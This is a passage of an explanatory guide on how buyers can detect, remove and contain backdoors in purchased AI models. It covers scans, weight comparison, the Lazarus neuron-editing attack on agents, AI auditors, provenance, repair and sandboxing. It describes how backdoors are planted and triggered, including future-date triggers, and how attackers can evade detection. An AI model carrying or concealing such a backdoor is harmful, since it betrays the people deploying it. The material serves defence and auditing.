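In these experiments, the researchers had to know the trigger because they used triggered prompts to find the features that responded to it. They also trained some autoencoders on text without any triggers, to approximate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. These still contained good detectors, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers again used triggered prompts to identify them. An auditor without such prompts would face tens of thousands of features with no indication of which ones mattered.

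The method also requires a lot of training and does not always work. The researchers trained each of the main autoencoders on 4 billion tokens, and they could not reliably train autoencoders on a 24-billion-parameter model. In some runs, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation stopped most of the backdoor's effect, so the researchers could not test which features caused it. For now, sparse autoencoders are mainly useful for investigating a backdoor after another test has found its trigger.

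### Nudging unfamiliar images

Image classifiers allow a test that takes less computation. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes TRODO, which examines how a model responds to images unlike its training images. A ten-class model should be unsure about such an image and give each class a probability of around 10%. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor distorts the boundaries between classes and leaves blind spots, where the model confidently assigns a class to unfamiliar images.

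TRODO looks for blind spots in four steps:

1. It distorts some of the buyer's clean images so heavily that they no longer show anything the model knows. If she has no clean images, it does the same to pictures from a public collection.
2. It records the model's confidence in each image, which is the probability of the most likely class.
3. It changes each image slightly, in ten small steps, in whatever direction raises that confidence most.
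4. It averages the rise in confidence over all the images and flags the model if the average is unusually large.

TRODO allows changes just large enough to bring a clean comparison model's average confidence up to 50%, and it bases its alarm threshold on that model's scores. The buyer needs the suspect model's weights to calculate the direction of each step, but doesn't need a collection of backdoored models.

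Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on five image datasets with eight kinds of attack, including patches, warps and input-dependent triggers. Half of the models were clean. The table gives the average share of models that each scan classified correctly, first for backdoors with a single target class and then for those that send each class to a different target.

| Scan | One target class | A different target for each class |
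|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55% | 23% |
| K-Arm | 65% | 54% |
| TRODO without clean images | 79% | 79% |
| TRODO with clean images | 91% | 88% |

The best of the nine older scans in the comparison scored 79% on the first kind of backdoor, and a different one scored 76% on the second.

The 23% for Neural Cleanse is odd, because a scan that passed every model would be right half the time. Neural Cleanse must have flagged most of the clean models and passed most of the backdoored ones. Since it looks for one class that stands out, it should pass nearly every model when every class is a target. The older scans may have been run with unsuitable settings, in which case TRODO's lead is smaller than it appears in the table.

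TRODO no longer leads on models from the first five TrojAI image rounds, where it judged 82% of the models correctly on average and K-Arm judged 84%. TRODO took a little over two minutes per model, compared with 18 for K-Arm. On a later round with more demanding image models, TRODO's accuracy was only 61%.

TRODO's results also depend on its settings. Its average accuracy on the first kind of backdoor dropped from 91% to 82% when the images were changed enough to lower the clean model's confidence to 30% instead of 50%. Of the seven values Mirzaei and colleagues tried, 50% gave the best result on four of the five datasets. A buyer whose model handles another kind of image can't be sure that 50% would work as well.

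TRODO assumes nothing about the trigger's shape, but it does assume that planting any trigger leaves blind spots that a small change can reach. An attacker who controls the training can try to prevent such blind spots. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained models in two ways intended to do this, TRODO's average accuracy fell to 85% for backdoors with one target and 76% for those with many. FeatureRE lost more accuracy against an attacker who adapted to it, although the two tests used different models and attacks.

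### Looking only at the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. It depends on planted backdoors leaving statistical traces in those parameters, and it learns to recognize the traces from models already known to be clean or backdoored.

For each layer, the analyst calculates statistics of the weights, such as the mean, the spread and the most extreme values. Some versions also calculate the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of these numbers indicate a backdoor. A simpler approach feeds selected weights straight into a linear classifier.

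Reese and colleagues report results for both approaches in the later TrojAI rounds. The table gives the ROC-AUC, and a dash means the report lists no result for that approach.

| TrojAI round | Statistics of the weights | Linear classifier on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.90 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.97 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.55 |
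| 14, game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – |

The linear results are for the version without reference weights. Subtracting a trusted model's weights raised the score to 0.96 in round 10 and 0.97 in round 15.

Many of these scores are excellent, and in most rounds the statistical method took less than an hour to judge all the models. But success in one round didn't guarantee success in the next round of the same kind. The score for malware detectors fell from 0.99 in round 17 to 0.72 in round 18. The log score in round 18 was 0.97, worse than always answering 0.5, so some wrong answers must have been confident. The linear classifier scored 0.90 on the object detectors in round 10 but little better than chance on those in round 13, where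 another team's method reached 0.93.

The order of the neurons causes some of the difficulty. Two networks can perform the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, and weights at the same position in the two files then play different roles. This is mainly a problem when each model started from random weights, because models that started from the same pre-trained network still have their neurons lined up.

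Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes the problem but also discards the information about where each weight was. On handwritten-digit models trained from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one group of round 11 models trained from pre-trained networks, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80. A buyer therefore has to know at least what the vendor started training from to choose the right version of the test.

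Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy also fell as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger were held fixed. They suggest that a small network needs most of its capacity for its real task, so a backdoor has to change some weights conspicuously, while a large network has spare capacity and can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. A large network also has more weights to measure, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which measurements matter. They caution that the comparison mixes different architectures, some of which may show backdoors more clearly than others. In the programme's later phases, as models grew, trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach.

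The need for example models is itself a serious obstacle. The linear classifier used 120 to 288 training models per round. A buyer of a small image classifier could train that many, and 20 were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95 in one experiment with clothing images. For a language model with billions of parameters, training even 20 would cost far more than most buyers could justify.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, developed a version that can work without a collection. It examines only the last layer, which has one row of weights per class. If a trigger sends every image to one class, that class has to cover a much wider range of internal patterns than the others, and positive weights tend to build up in its row. The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest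 neighbour by the range of all the values. If nine of ten classes had sums ranging from 9 to 11 and the tenth had a sum of 15, the result would be 4/6, or 0.67. This is above the usual cut-off for ten values, about 0.47, so the test would flag the tenth class.

This test takes almost no compute, but it covers only triggers that work on every class and networks whose last internal activations are never negative. Normal variation between rows also differs by architecture, so the team recommends setting the threshold on known models where possible, which again requires a collection of models.

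Reese and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive adversary can attack any of these versions, because someone who controls the training can also shape the statistics of the weights. Even without such an adversary, compressing a model can change its weights in ways that imitate or obscure the traces of a backdoor. A positive result is also hard to act on, because it gives the buyer only a probability, not a trigger to show the vendor. Reese and colleagues suggest a quick first screen with weight analysis, followed by trigger inversion, which can supply a trigger. This would save time, but any backdoored model that passed the first screen would never be tested with trigger inversion.

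## What do provenance checks, repair and containment add?

Many purchased language models are modified versions of a public one. If the buyer can get a trusted copy of that public model, she can use its weights as a reference to see what the vendor changed. In two TrojAI rounds, subtracting reference weights made weight analysis more accurate.

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that someone with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor in an AI agent (a language model that runs commands and uses other software) by editing fewer than ten neurons. They call the technique Lazarus. One edited model still solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks, against 41 for the original, so an ordinary capability test would probably not raise suspicion. Microsoft, where the researchers work, announced the result in its post *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI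 model neurons*. The company has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

### Comparing the model with its declared base

Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, legitimate finetuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons tends to change a few weight vectors a lot.

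A buyer can measure the relative change in each neuron's weights as

‖*w′* − *w*‖ / ‖*w*‖

where *w* is the list of weights in the base model and *w′* is the same list in the delivered one. Suppose that a model has 36 layers of 12,000 neurons with weights of similar overall size, and that finetuning changes each neuron by 1%. Someone then alters seven neurons by 100%. Over the whole model, the root-mean-square change rises only from 1.00% to 1.08%, which would look normal. But if the buyer ranks the neurons by relative change, those seven come first, each with a change 100 times the usual size. She therefore needs to compare the models neuron by neuron.

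An exact comparison finds every altered weight, but the buyer still has to judge whether the changes are harmless. Most of the backdoors described so far came from training on poisoned examples, which can change weights as broadly as legitimate finetuning does, so a search for concentrated edits could easily miss them. Such a search could also flag legitimate changes, for instance when a vendor trains only a few layers.

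Compression also complicates the comparison. Many downloadable models are quantised, meaning their weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly changes nearly every weight. A buyer who needs a quantised model can avoid the problem by downloading the original and quantising it herself. She can also ask a vendor to deliver finetuning as an adapter, a small file of changes to add to a base model she has obtained independently. The adapter could still contain a backdoor, but she would know that the vendor had not changed the base model.

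The comparison does not test the base model. If poisoned web pages planted a backdoor during the original training, both models may contain it, and subtracting one from the other would hide it.

### AI agents as auditors

Microsoft also recommends asking advanced AI agents to audit weights. Zeng and colleagues tested two commercial models as auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 114 models the team had edited and 103 unedited public ones. Each auditor received one model at a time and had up to two hours to inspect its weights and run it. The auditors had no reference weights, did not know the trigger, and could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

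| Auditor | Models audited | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra gave no model a clean verdict, so a buyer who required one would have rejected every model. Opus gave clean verdicts to 96 of the unedited models, but also to 41% of the edited ones.

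An undecided result from Astra is better evidence that a model is unedited than a clean verdict from Opus. If 1% of models contained edits like these, the chance that a given model was one of them would be 0.28% if Astra's result was undecided and 0.44% if Opus's verdict was clean.

Zeng and colleagues also turned the patterns the auditors had noticed, along with others they expected from the editing method, into an automatic test. They fitted it on 151 of the models and tried it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 unedited ones, a miss rate of 9% and a false alarm rate of 10%. These figures are probably optimistic for a buyer, because all the edited models came from the same family of edits to three base models, so the test was fitted on models very similar to those it was tried on.

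Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft's recommendation came without operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The paper does give rates, but only from a laboratory collection, so his objection still applies to a company that wants to audit thousands of unfamiliar models. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that auditors would catch an attacker who designs an edit to evade them.

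Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote Microsoft's paper, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", according to Help Net Security. He thinks reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights, which makes it important to know where the model came from.

### What a signature proves

A buyer can calculate a file's hash and compare it with the publisher's to check that the file is the one the publisher released. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long, that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the file changes. Cryptographers know of no practical way to make a different file with the same hash under the standard methods, so if the hashes match, the buyer almost certainly has the publisher's file.

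The buyer must get the publisher's hash from somewhere the attacker does not control. If it sits on the same download page as the model, someone who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature addresses this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a replacement file.

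A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the holder of the key signed it. This protects the buyer from tampering in storage or during delivery. If she checks whose signature the file carries, she can also detect an altered copy uploaded under a similar name. A signature doesn't protect her from an employee who edited the model before the company signed it, from poisoned training data, or from a dishonest vendor who signs a backdoored model.

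Zeng and colleagues also suggest signing a manifest that records the model's origins, its earlier versions and each finetuning step. They mention two existing services, AIBOM and C2PA, which began as a way to authenticate photographs and other media. A signed manifest gives the buyer specific claims to check and makes it harder for the vendor to change its account later. They stress that provenance establishes who signed a model and whether it has changed, not whether it is safe. They also recommend repeating the integrity check after delivery, because somebody could alter the model on the buyer's own servers.

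The platform that distributes a model can do some of this work. Microsoft's measures for its Foundry platform include checking models' origins and admitting only trusted publishers, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Microsoft already offers malware scanning for high-visibility models and is working on cryptographic signatures and automatic weight analysis.

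### Disclosing the data and repeating the training

If a vendor discloses the training data, the buyer can look for poisoned examples. Reading through a large language model's training data to find them is hopeless, because 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Disclosure is more useful after somebody discovers a poisoned source, because the buyer can then check whether her model was trained on it. It also helps with small finetuning datasets, since a person can read a few thousand examples.

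The disclosed data may not be the data the vendor used. To check, the buyer or an auditor can repeat the training and compare the resulting weights. This requires the same data, code, starting weights, settings and random numbers. Even then, the weights may differ slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them and graphics cards do not always add them in the same order. Vendors can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Otherwise, the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a small edit to the weights might fall within that margin.

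Repeating the training from scratch also costs about as much as the original run, which rules it out for most buyers of large models. A vendor could save intermediate checkpoints so that an auditor can repeat only a few randomly chosen stretches of training. This would catch widespread cheating but would not reliably catch a single act of sabotage. If a vendor tampered with one of 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeated ten, the chance of catching it would be 1%.

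Finetuning is far cheaper to repeat than pretraining. A buyer who has the data and the recipe could finetune the original publisher's base model herself and use the result, so she would not need to trust the vendor's weights.

She should also choose the random numbers used in training. In one kind of undetectable backdoor described earlier, the trainer tampers only with these numbers, so repeating the training with the vendor's numbers would reproduce the backdoor exactly. Fresh random numbers would remove it. Neither precaution helps if the data is poisoned, because even honest retraining on that data would introduce the backdoor again.

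### Repair without a diagnosis

A buyer could try to remove any backdoor without first determining whether one exists. The most obvious way is to finetune the model on clean data, but training mainly changes behaviour that causes errors on the training examples. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors for training to correct. It may weaken as the model's weights change, but it can survive, as it did in Gu and colleagues' retrained traffic-sign detector.

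Zeng and colleagues cite similar results for language models. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors persisted through additional safety training, and Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted during pretraining can survive later clean training. Hubinger and colleagues also found that training a model on prompts that provoke its bad behaviour can teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely. Such a model would look safer in tests while its backdoor still worked.

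Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, and assumes that some of them serve only the backdoor. The buyer then finetunes the model to recover lost accuracy. Removing too many neurons can damage rare but legitimate abilities. Zeng and colleagues describe pruning as the existing defence most closely related to their attack, but caution that their results do not establish whether any particular pruning rule would remove it.

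In distillation, a second model is trained to imitate the suspect's answers to ordinary prompts. If no prompt contains the trigger, the second model is trained on no examples of the target behaviour. Distillation is a stronger repair than finetuning the suspect if the second model starts from weights the buyer trusts. It also costs more, and the second model is usually less capable than the suspect. The second model can also inherit any bias that the suspect shows on ordinary prompts, such as a slight preference for one company's products.

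Unlearning targets the trigger directly. If a scan has recovered a small patch that turns stop signs into speed limits, the buyer can paste the patch onto stop signs, label them correctly, and train the model on the results. When she has no trigger, she can alternate between searching for the change δ that does the most harm and training the model to withstand it:

min over θ of max over δ of average loss(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*)

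Here θ is the model's weights, *x* is a clean input and *y* is its correct answer. Unlearning an unknown trigger has the same weakness as a trigger-recovery scan, because the search for δ has to be limited. A method that searches for faint changes or small patches will train the model to withstand those, but may leave intact a backdoor that uses another kind of trigger.

Researchers can measure how well a repair worked because they planted the trigger and can try it again. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can check only that the model still does its ordinary job. Some backdoors lie dormant until the buyer adapts the model, so finetuning could activate a backdoor instead of removing it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. For now, repair is worth considering as an extra precaution for a model the buyer already has reason to trust, but it is a poor reason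 to accept one that has failed a test.

### When removal needs no detection

For some tasks, a method can provably remove a backdoor even if nobody could detect it. The method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the structure of the correct answers instead of examining the model.

A classic example shows how this can work. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits and that the correct answer *f*(*x*) says whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even. The buyer has a model that gives the right answer on 99% of all strings, but its vendor has secretly chosen some strings on which it is wrong. To find the answer for a string *x*, she picks a random string *r* and combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Call the result *x* ⊕ *r*. The correct answers, written as 0 for even and 1 for odd,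 satisfy

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ *f*(*r*)

She asks the model about *r* and *x* ⊕ *r* and combines its answers. Even if *x* is the vendor's trigger, each of these two strings is completely random on its own, so the model has a 1% chance of being wrong about each, and the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. This disables the backdoor without her having to find it or look at the weights. If she repeats the procedure with five random strings and takes a majority vote, the error falls below one in 10,000.

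Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this kind for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain other functions with a simple mathematical structure. Recognising traffic signs and writing code have no known structure of this sort. For example, nobody can work out what a photograph shows from a classifier's answers about two images of random static. The method therefore doesn't yet help a buyer of an image classifier or a language model.

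### Rejecting suspicious inputs at run time

A buyer who can't remove a backdoor may still be able to stop the trigger from reaching the model by screening inputs. Screening has an advantage over every acceptance test because it examines the actual triggered input when an attacker sends it.

One test for images blends each incoming picture with several ordinary ones and records how the model classifies the blends. A normal stop sign becomes hard to recognise, so the answers vary. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer. The system measures the variation by the entropy

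*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of blends that the model assigns to class *k*. If the answers divide evenly among four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If every blend comes out as a speed limit, it is 0, and the system rejects the picture. The test assumes that the trigger survives blending and overrides whatever else the picture shows, so it may miss triggers that are faint or work only on certain classes.

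A separate language model can check text inputs for words that are unlikely in their context. This works best when the trigger is a meaningless string. It is unlikely to catch a date, a company name or an ordinary phrase, because these also occur in legitimate requests.

If an agent processes 10,000 inputs a day and the test wrongly rejects 1% of them, false alarms will interrupt legitimate work 100 times a day. A low threshold for rejection makes more sense for a classifier that controls entry to a building than for an assistant that summarises meetings. A correct rejection, though, may give the buyer a real trigger that she can use for unlearning or share with other buyers.

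### Limiting what a triggered agent can do

Containment limits the damage from a backdoor even if nobody detects it, and it works whether the trigger is a patch, a phrase or a date. Microsoft recommends several such controls for agents, and Zeng and colleagues add that users should log commands, file changes and network connections.

| Control | Harm it limits | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent only the permissions it needs | Theft or destruction of other files, passwords and systems | Damage to whatever the task does require |
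| Running its commands in an isolated sandbox | Damage to the rest of the computer and the company's network | Bad code or documents that staff later copy out |
| Restricting outbound network access | Downloads of an attacker's programs and transmission of stolen data | Leaks through sites that the agent may still visit |
| Requiring human approval for high-impact actions | Deletions, payments or permission changes that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Actions that look routine, or that a tired reviewer approves |
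| Logging what the agent does | Repeated or prolonged attacks, once someone notices them | The first attack |

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's program once the date reaches 2027. If the agent's network access were restricted, the download would fail unless the agent could reach the program through a permitted site. If the download succeeded, a sandbox would confine the program to the files inside the sandbox, and a password that the agent never had would still be safe.

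These controls can matter more than a better scan. In the earlier example, a clean scan lowered the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.56%. If containment prevented 90% of the possible damage, it would cut the expected loss by 90%, with or without a scan.

Containment works less well when the harm lies in the answer itself. A traffic-sign model needs no extra permissions to misread a stop sign, and a language model can give dangerous medical advice without network access. The buyer then needs an independent check on the answers, such as a map of stop sign locations. Similarly, the sandbox protects the company while the agent writes insecure code, but not after the company installs it, so somebody has to review the code before then.

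### What governments ask of buyers

Official guidance has focused on provenance and containment. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK tell organisations to verify the origin and integrity of model files with digital signatures and checksums. They also advise inspecting imported models in a secure environment before using them, and running AI-specific scanners for malicious code where available.

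In *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask organisations to assess the security of any outside model provider. They recommend treating third-party models as untrusted code by scanning and isolating them on import. Passing a scan for malicious code is little evidence that a model's weights contain no backdoor.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does discuss reconstructing triggers as a possible defence against backdoors, but it is a catalogue of attacks and defences, not a standard for accepting models. None of these three publications requires a trigger-recovery scan or treats a clean scan as enough to accept a model. All three predate Microsoft's 2026 scanner and the Lazarus paper, so later guidance may go further.

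### A worked acceptance procedure

Suppose a software company wants to buy a coding agent that a contractor has finetuned from a public model with 8 billion parameters. The agent will read and edit the company's code and run tests. The company could proceed as follows.

1. It asks the contractor for the name and version of the base model, the finetuning data and code, and a signed manifest. These documents establish what the contractor claims to have done. If the contractor refuses to name the base, the company can't carry out the most informative checks and should probably look elsewhere.

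2. It downloads the base model from the original publisher and verifies the signature. It also checks the signature on the contractor's model and scans all the files for malware on an isolated computer. This establishes that both sets of files are the ones their publishers signed, and reduces the risk that loading them will run harmful code. It does not show that either publisher was honest.

3. It compares the two models neuron by neuron. If a few neurons have changed far more than the rest, the company asks for an explanation that it can reproduce, and rejects the model if it gets none. A broad pattern of changes makes a small direct edit less likely, but a backdoor from poisoned finetuning data remains possible.

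4. It reads or samples the finetuning data, then repeats the finetuning on its own copy of the base with its own random numbers. If the result performs as well as the contractor's model, the company adopts its own version. This removes the need to trust the contractor's weights, but not the data or the base. If repeating the work costs too much, the company continues with the contractor's model and a higher level of suspicion.

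5. It runs a trigger-recovery scan and at least one test that works differently, such as activation-matched finetuning with the verified base as the trusted model. It also tries likely triggers, including future dates, the company's name and the error messages that its software produces. During these tests, the agent works in a sandbox with fake passwords, and a tool checks its code for security flaws. Clean results lower the probability of a backdoor within the families these tests cover. A recovered trigger that produces a harmful command is enough to reject the model.

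6. It decides whether to attempt a repair. If the model has passed every check, the company may reasonably leave it alone, because further training could damage it and the company would have no trigger with which to measure the benefit. If it does modify the model, it repeats the scans and capability tests on the new version.

7. It deploys the agent in a sandbox that contains only the project it is working on, with access to a short list of websites. The agent has no passwords for live systems. A person reviews its code before release and approves any command that changes permissions or deletes data outside the project. These limits hold even if every earlier test missed the backdoor, though a subtle flaw could still get past the reviewer.

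8. It records the hash of the accepted model and checks it whenever the agent starts. When the contractor sends an update, the company compares the new weights with both the base and the version it accepted, then runs the tests again. The hash shows that the company is still using the model it tested, and the comparison shows what the contractor has changed since.
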